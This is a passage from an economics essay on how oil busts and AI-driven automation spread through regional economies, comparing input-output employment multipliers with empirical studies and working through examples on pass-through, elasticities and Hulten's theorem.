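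The time-series figure and the multiplier also cover different things. A booming world economy raises the price of oil and may also raise demand for Kern's crops, and the property-tax effect does not require any purchase from a supplier. Both would make the time-series figure larger. The multiplier leaves out the farms and warehouses that would hire some of the laid-off oil workers, so it overstates what the county would lose. Comparing the two figures therefore can't test the network theory, whether they differ by 8,000 jobs, as they do here, or match exactly.

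### Suppliers, former colleagues and shops

Canada offers a more direct test. The oil price crash of 2014–16 hit the country's best-paid industry and pushed Alberta into recession. *The Worker-Level Impact of Resource Sector Shocks* (Khushboo and Laliberte, 2025) follows workers outside oil and gas through the crash and measures the strength of each worker's connection to the industry in three ways.

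Supplier exposure is the share of an industry's sales in a province that goes to oil and gas, directly or through other industries. In the invented region, with exporters replacing oil and gas, services would have an exposure of 40 percent ($200m of $500m in sales). Trade and transport would have an exposure of 19 percent, with 16 percent from direct sales to exporters and 3 percent from sales to services (8 percent of its sales multiplied by services' 40 percent exposure).

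Labour-market exposure belongs to the firm rather than the industry:

LMⱼ = (workers who left firm j for oil and gas the following year, summed over 2006–2012) / (workers at firm j, summed over 2006–2012)

A firm with a steady 100 employees that lost 14 of them to oil over those seven years has an exposure of 14/700, or 2 percent. The idea is that former colleagues in oil pass on job leads and references, so the people who stay can credibly threaten to follow them and bargain for better pay. When oil stops hiring, the threat is no longer credible. This process involves no exchange of goods or services, so it does not appear in an input-output table.

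Local-demand exposure is a product of two shares:

LD = (oil and gas workers' share of earnings in the area) × (1 − share of the industry's sales that leave the province)

If oil workers earn a fifth of the wages in an area, a restaurant there that sells only to locals has an exposure of 0.20, while a furniture factory that ships 90 percent of its output to other provinces has an exposure of 0.02. Khushboo and Laliberte average this measure over each firm's employees because the data record where workers live in more detail than where firms are.

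The data are Canadian tax records that match workers to employers. The sample consists of people who were at least 25 in 2010 and at most 54 in 2013, kept the same main employer in the same province throughout, and earned at least $5,000 a year. About 5 million people qualify, and Khushboo and Laliberte use a random fifth of them, whom they follow from 2009 to 2019. They then estimate

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜIO + δₜLM + θₜLD + λ + εᵢₜ

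where y is a worker's income, IO is supplier exposure, αᵢ absorbs whatever is permanently different about that worker, and λ stands for effects specific to each industry in each year and to each province in each year. A bad year for Canadian construction, or for everyone in Alberta, therefore doesn't count as an effect of exposure. The coefficients γ, δ and θ show whether more exposed workers did worse than less exposed ones once the price fell.

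| Route | Income loss per standard deviation of exposure | Loss for the most exposed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier links | about 2% | about 5% |
| Labour market | about 2% | about 4% |
| Local spending | about 0.5% | about 2% |

Oil and gas workers had lost 24 percent of their income by 2016, compared with a weighted mix of workers from other industries whose incomes had followed the same path before the crash. They recovered none of it over the next three years. Workers outside oil each lost much less, but there are far more of them.

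The supplier effect remains when Khushboo and Laliberte estimate it alongside the labour-market and local-spending effects, which is the strongest support here for using input-output tables at all. The coefficients are only slightly larger when they estimate each route on its own, so the supplier effect isn't just local spending or lost bargaining power. Losses through supplier links also appear across the whole range of exposure, whereas labour-market losses begin only above a threshold and local-spending losses appear only in the most exposed tenth of workers.

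In the labour market, a route that appears in no input-output table did as much damage as the route the tables describe best. An analyst who correctly applied a perfect table for Canada in 2014 would have missed all the damage from the first route.

The weak result for local spending is weaker evidence against Type II multipliers, which add the induced effect, than it first appears. In Canada, local spending mattered about a quarter as much as supplier links, whereas IMPLAN's estimate for Kern has nearly as many induced jobs as indirect ones (3,800 against 4,163). But the Canadian estimate includes province-by-year effects, which remove any fall in spending that all of Alberta shared, and much of the induced effect may be a shared fall of this kind. The Canadian comparison also uses standard deviations, which measure how much exposure varies between workers, and one standard deviation represents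 a different amount of lost business for local spending than for supplier links.

There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. It is a preliminary draft, and in one place it describes the local-spending effect as about half the size of the other two rather than a quarter. It measures incomes, which can fall without anyone losing a job, while an employment multiplier is used to forecast jobs. Khushboo and Laliberte also found no significant fall in the total revenue of oil and gas firms, although any quantity-model calculation starts with a fall in the industry's output. They note that their revenue measure includes investment income and government support, which may have hidden a fall in sales.

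The losses through supplier links and the labour market fell mainly on low-skilled workers at low-paying firms, and the losses through all three routes fell mainly on people aged 30 or under. A standard multiplier gives the number of jobs at risk in each supplying industry but doesn't distinguish senior engineers from new recruits. Khushboo and Laliberte regard their estimates as lower bounds because the sample leaves out anyone without a stable job before the crash.

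### Regions that produce oil and regions that use it

A higher oil price leads companies in oil-producing places such as Kern and Alberta to drill more and buy more from their suppliers. Most places only buy oil, so for companies there the price rise is a cost. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2015), in *Networks and the Macroeconomy*, show that in a Cobb-Douglas economy demand shocks and supply shocks travel in opposite directions along the supply chain.

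The Boston Fed's *Reassessing the U.S. Economy's Vulnerability to Oil Shocks* compares how oil shocks affect employment in states with large and small oil industries. It was published in 2026, after the conflict between the United States and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. It defines an oil shock as a rise in the oil price above its highest level of the previous 12 months. By that definition, the 2026 shock was about 33 percent. Using data for 1997–2024, the paper estimates that a year after a shock of that size, employment growth is 1.7 percentage points higher in Texas than in a state with average oil production, and 0.4 points lower in Massachusetts, which has almost no oil industry.

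Some of the extra jobs in oil states are outside the oil industry. The paper also compares a state at the 90th percentile for oil production with one at the 10th. Employment grows by 1.9 points more in the high-production state, or by 1.1 points more excluding mining and logging, the category that contains oil extraction. Since that category has only a few percent of the jobs even in oil states, somewhat more than half of the additional jobs must be in other industries. That implies a multiplier of a little over 2, close to IMPLAN's 2.1 for Kern.

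The match deserves little weight. Kern's 7,188 direct jobs include refinery and pipeline workers, whom the Boston Fed paper counts outside mining. The paper's method also compares states with one another, so it cannot show whether Texas gains jobs in absolute terms or only loses fewer than Massachusetts. Still, its estimate comes from employment records, without using an input-output table, and is about the size that the tables predict.

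National figures can hide these local effects. In the 1970s, a 33 percent oil shock was associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentage points in US employment growth over the following year. Since around 2010, when domestic production took off, the estimated effect has been close to zero. One suggested explanation is that gains in oil states now offset losses elsewhere, though the national estimates are presented as associations rather than proof of cause.

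*Not All Regions Are Alike* (Brucal and Roberts, 2018) studied 48 states from 1973 to 2013 and found that the effect of an oil price rise depends on what caused it and on how much oil a state produces relative to what it consumes. Kern produces oil, but its farms and hauliers also buy diesel. A regional forecast therefore has to run the quantity model for oil sellers and the price model for oil users, then combine two results with opposite signs.

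Energy users also adapt to higher prices. Kim and Goetz (2026), in *The impact of energy price shocks on US local industries*, found that between 2001 and 2019 energy price rises reduced states' GDP in the short run and made their industries more energy-efficient in the long run. Greater efficiency lowers the input coefficient for energy, so an input-output table compiled before the shock gradually becomes out of date.

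### Louisiana after 2014

Louisiana shows how fixed coefficients can become outdated over a decade. *Echoes of the boom in hydraulic fracturing* (Kolker, Habans and Cowan, 2026) traces the state's economy through the same price crash that hit Canada. Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas from shale by forcing fluid into the rock, had helped cause the crash by raising US output. Employment in oil and gas extraction and its support services in Louisiana fell from 49,885 in 2014 to 31,529 in 2017, and to 26,567 by 2024.

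Kolker and colleagues note that estimates of how many other jobs depend on oil jobs come from static input-output models built on past data. Such a model would have predicted the right direction of change in one part of Louisiana, the Houma-Thibodaux area, which depends on offshore drilling. Total employment there fell by 15.6 percent between 2014 and 2017. A model with a large multiplier predicts losses on that scale, well beyond the drilling companies, when the industry at the start of the chain contracts.

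In Lake Charles, in the same state, employment by contrast rose by 29 percent between 2011 and 2018, as companies built chemical plants and terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas. In neighbouring Cameron Parish, the number of jobs peaked at 12,500, more than twice the resident population. Then construction finished, and by 2025 employment in the Lake Charles area was only about 8 percent above its level in the early 2010s.

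An input-output table from 2010 could not have predicted this. Louisiana exported no liquefied gas that year, so the table would have contained no purchases from which to calculate the new industry's coefficients. An analyst who knew from other sources that the terminals were coming could have added them by hand, and the multipliers might then have given a fair estimate of the construction jobs. A static model also cannot predict when a building boom will end.

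Kolker and colleagues do not estimate a multiplier or compare Louisiana with a similar place that escaped the crash, and hurricanes and the pandemic also affected their data. Their evidence therefore cannot establish how many of the lost jobs were due to oil. It is much clearer on the labour coefficient, the number of jobs per barrel. Across the United States, employment in extraction and support services fell by 38 percent between 2014 and 2024, from 636,083 to 395,610, although oil production rose. Jobs per barrel must therefore have fallen by more than 38 percent. Kolker and colleagues mention labour-saving automation as one of the changes that tend to come with new investment in the industry. An analyst who knew in 2014 how much oil the country would produce in 2024, but assumed that jobs per barrel would stay the same, would have forecast a rise in oil employment.

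## What changes when the shock is automation

An oil bust lowers final demand, the f in the jobs formula ΔL = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹Δf, and the loss spreads upstream to suppliers. Automation lowers ℓ, the number of jobs per unit of output, which also fell in American oil fields after 2014. When an accountancy firm automates its bookkeeping, for example, its clients still want their accounts done, but the firm needs fewer people to do them.

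If only the labour coefficients change, total employment changes by

ΔL = Σⱼ Δℓⱼxⱼ.

Output x equals (I − A)⁻¹f, and neither A nor f has changed, so every industry produces what it did before. The quantity model therefore predicts job losses only in the industry that automates.

Suppose service firms in the invented region cut their labour coefficient from 8 jobs per $1m of output to 4. They still produce $500m of services, so 2,000 of their 4,000 jobs disappear. They also still buy $50m of trade and transport, and exporters still buy $200m of services, so no other industry loses jobs and the employment multiplier is 1.

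If the same 2,000 jobs disappeared because customers stopped buying services, service output would have to fall by $250m. Service firms would then buy $25m less trade and transport, and that industry would lose 250 jobs. An analyst who applies an ordinary employment multiplier to an automation layoff adds those 250 losses to the forecast, although the model behind the multiplier doesn't imply them when the cause is automation.

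A forecast of zero is still poor because it leaves out the groceries and haircuts that 2,000 people with smaller incomes no longer buy, and because it assumes that customers don't respond when services become cheaper to produce.

### The cost saving

Suppose each service job costs $50,000 a year, and the firms pay an AI provider outside the region $0.05 per $1 of output for the software that replaces half their staff. A unit is the amount that $1 bought at the start.

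| Cost of one unit of services | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and transport | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Wages | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| AI from outside the region | $0.00 | $0.05 |
| Everything else | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.85 |

Restrepo's formula gives the same answer. Labour is 40 percent of costs, software takes over half of labour's tasks, and each automated task costs 75 percent less, so total costs fall by 15 percent.

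In the price model, if service firms pass on the whole saving, their price falls by 15 percent. This lowers costs downstream for exporters, which use a fifth of a unit of services per unit of output, so the price of exports falls by 3 percent. Trade and transport firms supply the service firms but buy no services, so their price doesn't change.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the standard names for the two effects at work here, displacement and productivity. In its model, AI raises output per worker whether it replaces or complements labour, but raises wages only if it complements labour. The regional example holds wages at $50,000, so it leaves out any effect on them. If 2,000 job-seekers drove pay down, costs would fall in every local industry, and by more than the price model shows.

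### Why cost shocks and demand shocks travel in opposite directions

The two basic models treat prices and quantities separately, so we can't use them to check whether this downstream pattern holds once firms respond to prices. The Cobb-Douglas economy, in which every buyer devotes a fixed share of its spending to each product, includes both and still has an exact solution.

Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi begin with prices. Let gⱼ be the productivity gain in industry j, meaning the percentage by which its output rises from the same inputs. Measure all prices relative to the wage. A firm's costs then change with the prices of its inputs, each weighted by its expenditure share, less the productivity gain:

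(% change in pⱼ) = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ × (% change in pᵢ) − gⱼ

This is the price model again, in percentages. Write hᵢⱼ for the entries of the Leontief inverse, and the solution is

(% change in pⱼ) = −Σᵢ gᵢhᵢⱼ.

An industry's price depends on its own productivity and that of its direct and indirect suppliers, but not on its customers' productivity.

Next comes revenue. Households spend a fixed fraction βᵢ of their income Y on product i, and industry j spends a fixed fraction aᵢⱼ of its revenue Rⱼ on it, so

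Rᵢ = βᵢY + Σⱼ aᵢⱼRⱼ.

This equation has no productivity term, and Y doesn't change when measured in wages, so each industry earns the same revenue before and after the shock. (An industry's revenue divided by GDP is its Domar weight.) Prices fall in the industry that became more productive and in all its direct and indirect customers, so with revenue unchanged, the quantities they sell must rise in proportion. The more productive industry's suppliers have the same revenue and price as before, so they sell the same quantity.

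A demand shock spreads in the opposite direction, from an industry to its suppliers. Extra government orders don't change prices, because prices in this model depend only on productivity. Customers of the favoured industry therefore have no reason to change anything, while its suppliers must produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues also include the effect of taxpayers cutting their own spending to fund the orders, which spreads to suppliers in the same way.

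VoxEU's *Networks and macroeconomic shocks* illustrates both cases with cars. Higher productivity in the tyre industry affects carmakers, while government spending on cars affects tyre makers.

The result that suppliers are unaffected may not hold for automation, though, because the model assumes a neutral productivity gain, one that stretches every input equally. A carmaker that becomes 10 percent more productive in this way makes 10 percent more cars from the same number of tyres. Payroll software reduces the number of clerks the carmaker needs, but not the number of tyres per car. If the carmaker then sells more cars, it has to buy more tyres, unless it uses fewer per car for some other reason.

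In the model, a productivity gain leaves employment unchanged in every industry, including customer industries whose output rises, because labour receives a fixed share of each industry's revenue and revenue doesn't change. Acemoglu and colleagues describe employment effects as proportional to output effects. Their equations imply this for demand shocks, but for productivity shocks they imply more output from the same workers. Automation can reduce employment in the model only by reducing labour's share of revenue, and only in the automating industry. Jobs can grow downstream only if customers spend more when prices fall, which Cobb-Douglas demand rules out.

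Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi list three assumptions that together rule out upstream effects of productivity: Cobb-Douglas behaviour by firms and households, constant returns to scale, and labour as the only factor of production. A real region is unlikely to satisfy all of them. If growing exporters bid up the rent on warehouses, for example, their suppliers' costs rise. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that even without Cobb-Douglas, downstream effects should still be larger than upstream effects, because price and quantity changes would at least partly offset each other for suppliers.

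Baqaee and Farhi set out the general case in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*. One set of their equations carries cost changes forward into customers' prices, and another carries changes in sales back to suppliers. I think automation follows this pattern, with a cost shock that moves downstream first and then a sales shock that moves back upstream. The size and sign of the sales shock depend on how customers respond.

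### A test on US factories

Acemoglu and colleagues used data on about 390 US manufacturing industries from 1991 to 2009 to check the directions in which two demand shocks and two supply shocks spread.

The first demand shock is competition from Chinese imports. Imports may grow fastest where US producers are already weak, so the study uses only the part of the growth that also appears in Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. The second is federal spending, which some industries depend on heavily and others not at all. Shipbuilders, for example, made 76 percent of their sales to the federal government.

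On the supply side, the study uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined. It also uses the number of US patents that foreign inventors filed in each industry's field as a sign of technical progress abroad.

For each industry and year they estimate

growth = year effect + c × (last year's growth) + b₁ × (own shock) + b₂ × (customers' shocks) + b₃ × (suppliers' shocks)

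with every shock lagged a year. The Leontief inverse of a 1992 table supplies the weights. For the tyre industry, b₂ measures what happens when a shock hits the industries that buy tyres, and so captures upstream travel. The coefficient b₃ measures what happens when a shock hits rubber and the tyre industry's other inputs, and so captures downstream travel.

The results below come from estimating all four shocks together. Each figure is the change in an industry's annual growth, in percentage points, after a favourable one-standard-deviation shock to all of its customers (supplier columns) or all of its suppliers (customer columns). "n.s." marks estimates not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

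| Shock | Suppliers' value added | Customers' value added | Suppliers' employment | Customers' employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer Chinese imports | 10.6 | −5.9 (n.s.) | 6.6 | −1.6 (n.s.) |
| More federal spending | 3.5 | −0.6 (n.s.) | 2.0 | −0.8 (n.s.) |
| Higher productivity | 3.0 | 6.2 | 1.3 (n.s.) | 1.9 (n.s.) |
| More foreign patents | 0.2 (n.s.) | 4.3 | 0.0 (n.s.) | 1.7 |

For value added, the directions of the effects largely match the theory. Demand shocks affect suppliers but not customers. Productivity shocks affect customers about twice as strongly as suppliers, although under strict Cobb-Douglas assumptions they wouldn't affect suppliers at all.

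The employment results are less reassuring for forecasting jobs after automation. Demand shocks move suppliers' employment about 60 percent as much as their value added. Supply shocks move customers' employment only 30 to 40 percent as much as their value added, and the productivity estimate is only weakly significant. That estimate shrinks almost to zero when the study allows broad industry groups to have their own trends. This fits the point that a cheaper input can raise a customer's output without raising its headcount.

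The supply-side evidence is also weaker for other reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues are fairly confident that the import and spending estimates are causal, but much less confident about those for productivity and patents, the shocks that resemble automation. The patent result disappears under an alternative method that traces effects through the growth of linked industries. Productivity growth in these factories was apparently not much like AI-driven displacement, because an industry's own employment growth rose by 0.7 points after a favourable productivity shock, whereas automation at fixed output would lower it.

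The study also reports large multipliers. Ten years after an import shock, the total effect on employment is 5.9 times the direct effect, and for federal spending it is 5.0 times. The theory requires shocks to other industries to count exactly as much as an industry's own. If they did, the links in the US input-output table would produce a multiplier of about 3. The rest arises because the estimated network effects are larger than the estimated own-shock effects. I would not apply that excess to a county, where much of the supply chain lies outside the boundary.

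Industries that tend to locate in the same commuting zones share each other's shocks, even after Acemoglu and colleagues account for purchases between them. These effects are strong for the two demand shocks, smaller for productivity and absent for patents in the employment data. Their size varies a lot between specifications, so the researchers treat them cautiously.

### Oil as a cost shock

Oil price shocks provide a second test of the downstream route in industries that use oil. A price rise affects these industries in the opposite way to automation, raising their costs instead of lowering them.

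Linn uses US manufacturing data for 1963–1982 to split the effects of oil shocks into higher energy costs (the direct effect), more expensive materials (the supply effect) and lost sales to energy-intensive customers (the demand effect). *Comovement of oil prices with US economic indicators over the business cycle* (Dissou and Karnizova, 2014) illustrates the supply effect with the example of paper, which takes a lot of energy to make. When oil prices rise, paper becomes more expensive, so publishers produce less.

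The supply effect accounts for more than half of the sensitivity of value added to the oil price, and the demand effect is relatively weak. *Why Do Energy Prices Matter?* (Linn 2009), the journal version of the study, puts the supply effect at about half and adds that it reduced plants' demand for labour. Existing plants made almost all of the adjustment by cutting production. Slightly fewer new plants opened, and closures were unaffected.

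Energy is a small part of most firms' costs, so the direct effect of a change in energy prices can't explain much. According to Dissou and Karnizova, Linn's main estimate of the effect on value added is about four times the average share of energy in costs. Links between industries can evidently turn a modest cost change into a substantial one.

Lee and Ni read the oil evidence differently in a 2002 study, concluding that an oil shock mainly reduces demand in almost all US industries and mainly reduces supply only in the most oil-intensive ones. Jo, Karnizova and Reza confirmed this in *Industry Effects of Oil Price Shocks* with two more decades of data. Price changes help distinguish the two effects. Output falls in nearly every industry after an oil shock, but refineries and chemical plants raise their prices, which indicates a fall in supply, while carmakers lower theirs, which indicates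 a fall in demand.

Both findings can be right because they define demand effects differently. Linn counts only lost sales to energy-intensive factories, while Lee and Ni also count the lost sale when a driver puts off buying a car because petrol is expensive. A cost shock from automation can likewise reach an industry through final customers who have never dealt with the firm where it started, and a table of purchases between industries will not record that route.

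### How many jobs come back

In the invented region, exports now cost 3 percent less. How much more outsiders buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price. Let it be 2, so that exports rise by 6 percent, or 60m units. The quantity model can handle this part, with the new labour coefficient for services:

| | Extra output (m units) | Jobs per 1m units | Jobs regained | Jobs lost to automation | Net change |
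|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | 60 | 2 | 120 | 0 | +120 |
| Services | 12 | 4 | 48 | 2,000 | −1,952 |
| Trade and transport | 7.2 | 10 | 72 | 0 | +72 |
| Total | | | 240 | 2,000 | −1,760 |

About 240 jobs return, four-fifths of them outside the industry that automated. The service firms lose 1,952 jobs and the region as a whole loses 1,760, so the employment multiplier is 0.9. An oil-style calculation can't give a multiplier below 1, because in a bust suppliers always lose jobs along with the industry hit first.

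Automation has also changed how the region will respond to future shocks. Each extra export job used to create 1.4 others and now creates only 1, because the services that exporters buy take half as many people to provide. The export multiplier has fallen from 2.4 to 2.0, even though purchasing patterns have not changed.

The figure of 240 holds only if the service firms pass on everything they save. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price. A firm with few local rivals may keep much of the saving as profit.

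| Elasticity of export demand | No pass-through | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 0 | 240 | 480 |

The price cut shrinks at each step of the chain where firms keep part of their saving. If service firms and exporters each keep half, prices for outside buyers fall by 0.75 percent instead of 3, and at an elasticity of 2 only 60 jobs return. If exporters sell at a world price, as Kern's oil producers do, they have no reason to cut it. They may still expand, because cheaper accountancy makes a marginal well profitable, but we can no longer use the elasticity of demand to calculate by how much.

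Even the most favourable cell in the table is far below 2,000. With full pass-through, the elasticity would have to be nearly 17 to regain every lost job through exports. This is because services are only a fifth of exporters' costs, so a 15 percent saving on services lowers those costs by only 3 percent, which limits how much exporters can cut prices for buyers outside the region.

Buyers who purchase services directly get the whole 15 percent price cut. The example holds their $300m of purchases fixed, but with an elasticity of 1 they would buy about 45m more units, which would support about 180 service jobs and 45 in trade and transport. That is nearly as many jobs as the exporters' response adds at an elasticity of 2. A forecaster should therefore ask early how much of the automating industry's output goes straight to final customers.

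### When suppliers gain and when they lose

Trade and transport firms gained the 72 jobs above because service firms and exporters produced more while buying the same amount of transport per unit. If the amount bought per unit is fixed, a supplier can't lose from a customer's automation unless the customer's output falls.

If an automating industry spends a fixed share of its revenue on each supplier, automation can raise or lower the suppliers' revenue, depending on η, the elasticity of demand for the industry's product. When the product's price falls by a small percentage d, the industry's output rises by η × d and its revenue changes by (η − 1) × d. Its suppliers therefore gain if η is above 1 and lose if it is below 1. If η is exactly 1, their revenue doesn't change, which is the Cobb-Douglas result.

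Demand for services in the example is far below that threshold. Service firms sell 2.4 percent more units at a price 15 percent lower, so their revenue falls from $500m to about $435m. If they held spending on trade and transport at 10 percent of revenue, and nothing else changed, they would spend $43.5m on it instead of $50m. That $6.5m cut is slightly larger than the extra $6m that exporters spend, so the supplier's gain of 72 jobs becomes a loss of about 5.

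So whether suppliers gain or lose depends on whether an automated office uses less transport per unit of work, which can't be calculated from the input-output table. A supplier can also lose more directly if its customers use AI to do its work themselves and stop buying it.

The elasticity depends on what competitors do. An elasticity of 2 makes sense if only this region's service firms adopt AI, because its exporters can then undercut exporters elsewhere. If service firms everywhere buy the same software, all exporters cut their prices by about 3 percent and none gains customers from another. Sales then grow only because buyers worldwide purchase more of the product at the lower price. If the elasticity of total demand for the product is 0.5, 60 jobs return instead of 240.

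A region that adopts late is even worse off. Its rivals' prices fall by 3 percent while its own do not change, and at an elasticity of 2 its exports drop by about 6 percent. Before any local firm has automated anything, the region loses 120 jobs in exports, 96 in services, and 72 in trade and transport, for a total of 288. As in an oil bust, final demand falls and the losses spread upstream, so the old multiplier of 2.4 gives the total exactly.

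## When fixed input shares hold and when they fail

In the invented region, trade and transport firms gained 72 jobs from automation under fixed quantities and lost about 5 under fixed expenditure shares. Neither rule is likely to be exactly right. How much the error matters depends on the size of the shock and how easily buyers can switch between inputs, which depends on how much time they have.

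### Small shocks and Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one industry raises GDP in proportion to that industry's Domar weight, its total sales divided by GDP:

d log Y = λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

Here Y is real GDP, Aᵢ is the industry's productivity and λᵢ is its Domar weight. A change of 0.01 in a logarithm is a change of about 1 percent, so if an industry with sales worth 5 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by 0.05 percent. The effect on GDP doesn't depend on anything else about the industry, including who its customers are and how easily they could do without it.

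The theorem holds because firms in a competitive economy have already chosen the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. After a tiny price change, they may switch a little from one input to another, but the input they give up was worth almost exactly as much to them as the input they gain. Switching therefore adds almost nothing, and nearly all the gain comes from producing existing output with fewer resources.

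Domar weights include sales to other firms, so they still account for purchases between industries. Nakano and Nishimura (2026) note in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* that in a Cobb-Douglas economy the weights equal households' spending shares multiplied by the Leontief inverse. Expenditure shares in that economy never change, so Hulten's theorem is exact for shocks of any size, and an old input-output table works as well as a new one.

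Hulten's result concerns output and can't be used to count lost jobs, because it assumes that the supply of labour is fixed and the labour market clears. Under those assumptions, every bookkeeper whom software replaces finds other work. The result is useful here because it shows when the shares in an input-output table are enough to judge the size of a shock.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, argue that Hulten's theorem misleads for larger shocks. Walmart and US electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so the theorem implies that losing a third of either would do equal damage. Losing the electricity would do more, because shoppers can go to another store but factories can't run without power.

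### Letting the share change

Baqaee and Farhi add a second-order term, which accounts for the change in the industry's share as the shock proceeds. Two economists at the Chicago Fed, David and Krane (2026), in *Assessing the Potential Impact of an Oil Price Shock*, applied the correction to the 2026 oil shock in July of that year. They use

Δlog Y = (s + ½Δs) × Δlog y

Δs = (1 − 1/σ) × s(1 − s) × Δlog y

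where y is the quantity of oil the economy uses, s is spending on oil as a share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between oil and other inputs. Their s is a Domar weight adjusted for trade: domestic output plus imports minus exports, divided by GDP. The first equation is Hulten's formula with the average of the old and new shares in place of the old one.

In their main case the price rises by 50 percent, the elasticity is 0.1 and oil's share starts at 2.75 percent. The calculation takes three steps:

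Δlog y = −0.1 × 0.50 = −0.05

Δs = (1 − 10) × 0.0275 × 0.9725 × (−0.05) = 0.012

Δlog Y = (0.0275 + 0.006) × (−0.05) = −0.0017

So oil use falls by 5 percent, oil's share of GDP rises by 1.2 percentage points, and GDP falls by 0.17 percent. The share rises because buyers pay 1.5 times the price for 0.95 times the quantity, so they spend about 1.43 times as much on oil. Hulten's formula alone would give a GDP loss of 0.14 percent.

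David and Krane also find that a higher elasticity makes the loss larger, because they hold the price rise constant. The last column below instead holds the fall in oil use at 5 percent. There, a higher elasticity makes the loss smaller, since buyers can switch away from oil more easily.

| Elasticity σ | Change in oil use after a 50% price rise | Change in GDP | Change in GDP if oil use falls by 5% |
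|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −2% | −0.07% | −0.22% |
| 0.10 | −5% | −0.17% | −0.17% |
| 0.30 | −15% | −0.48% | −0.15% |

These numbers are small for a shock that moved employment growth in Texas by more than a percentage point relative to other states. The formula nets gains in oil regions against losses elsewhere, and it assumes that wages and prices adjust immediately. David and Krane expect sticky wages and prices to increase the loss, and extra US drilling to reduce it.

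The correction matters more when the share changes a lot. Baqaee and Farhi apply it to the oil shocks of the 1970s and find that it raises the estimated loss of world output from 0.23 percent to 0.61 percent.

### Oil's share since the 1960s

By David and Krane's measure, real oil use in the United States has fallen from over 6 percent of GDP in the late 1960s to about 2 percent now. Spending on oil, however, averaged 2.6 percent of GDP in 1967–72 and virtually the same in 2020–24, so the price of oil relative to other goods must have roughly tripled.

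Cobb-Douglas predicts a constant share despite a tripled price. David and Krane suggest that the elasticity may be close to 1 in the very long run, although they put it at about 0.1 within a year of a shock and 0.3 after that. In the intervening years, the share was not constant. It jumped by about 5.5 percentage points in the late 1970s and early 1980s because drivers and factories could not quickly replace the cars and boilers they already had, and then it fell rapidly.

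For oil, then, it is fair to assume fixed quantities when forecasting next year and fixed expenditure shares when forecasting several decades ahead. Neither assumption fits well over the five or ten years that most regional plans cover. The long-run fit of fixed shares may also be partly coincidence, because oil use per unit of GDP would have fallen anyway as the economy moved from factories to services, a shift that had little to do with price. Comparing two averages fifty years apart cannot separate the effect of that shift from the effect of price.

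### Doubling an industry's output

AI works in the other direction, by making something more plentiful. Suppose an AI-exposed industry, such as business software or accountancy, has a 5 percent share and its supply doubles. A doubling is a change of 0.69 in the logarithm. With σ at 0.5,

Δs = (1 − 2) × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.69 = −0.033

Δlog Y = (0.05 − 0.016) × 0.69 = 0.023

so GDP rises by about 2.3 percent. Baqaee and Farhi also solve a simple case exactly, in which each industry sells straight to households and workers can't change industry. It provides a check on the approximation, and it gives the industry's revenue as well.

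| Elasticity σ | GDP gain, approximate | GDP gain, exact | Industry's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.5% | −47% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | +4% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.1% | +44% |

(The GDP figures are changes in logarithms; revenue is in ordinary percentages, after adjusting for the general price level.)

The elasticity changes the national gain by less than two percentage points, but it determines whether the industry's revenue falls by nearly half or rises by almost half. Revenue, shown in the last column, would matter far more than the national gain to a region that depends on the industry and to the local suppliers who rely on its spending. If customers have little use for twice as much accountancy, its price collapses and they get the benefit, wherever they live.

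When σ is below 1, a negative shock also lowers output more than a comparable positive shock raises it. By the approximate formula, halving the same industry's supply would reduce GDP by 4.6 percent, twice the gain from doubling it. Oil disruptions are negative shocks and automation is a positive one for output, so an analyst who predicts the gain from AI by scaling the damage from a past oil crisis will tend to overstate the gain.

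Baqaee and Farhi point out that this pattern holds between industries but reverses between firms in the same industry, which usually compete for the same customers. The σ = 2 row is therefore the better guide when one accountancy firm automates, and the σ = 0.5 row may be the better guide when all of them do.

The approximation is fairly accurate when supply doubles, but not when supply grows much more than that. It assumes that the industry's share keeps changing at its initial rate, so with σ at 0.5, doubling supply lowers the share to 1.7 percent, compared with 2.6 percent in the exact solution. If supply triples, the formula makes the share negative. If supply rises tenfold, it gives a 1.1 percent fall in GDP, when the exact result is a 4.6 percent gain. More of a useful product can't make this economy poorer, so the fall is purely an error of the approximation. A tenfold increase changes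 the logarithm of supply by 2.3, compared with 0.05 in the oil calculation. Increases of that size are easier to imagine for AI than for oil because software can spread to new users at little extra cost.

### Weak links

Even in the exact solution, with σ at 0.5 and a 5 percent share, an infinite supply of the industry's product would raise GDP by only 5.3 percent, because everything else would be as scarce as before.

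*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of economic growth on this idea. Output depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, so the scarcest tasks, which the paper calls weak links, limit total output. Within each task, as in Restrepo's model, firms use either people or machines, whichever is cheaper. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

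Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US private business income fell from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The price of computing power fell faster than its quantity grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1.

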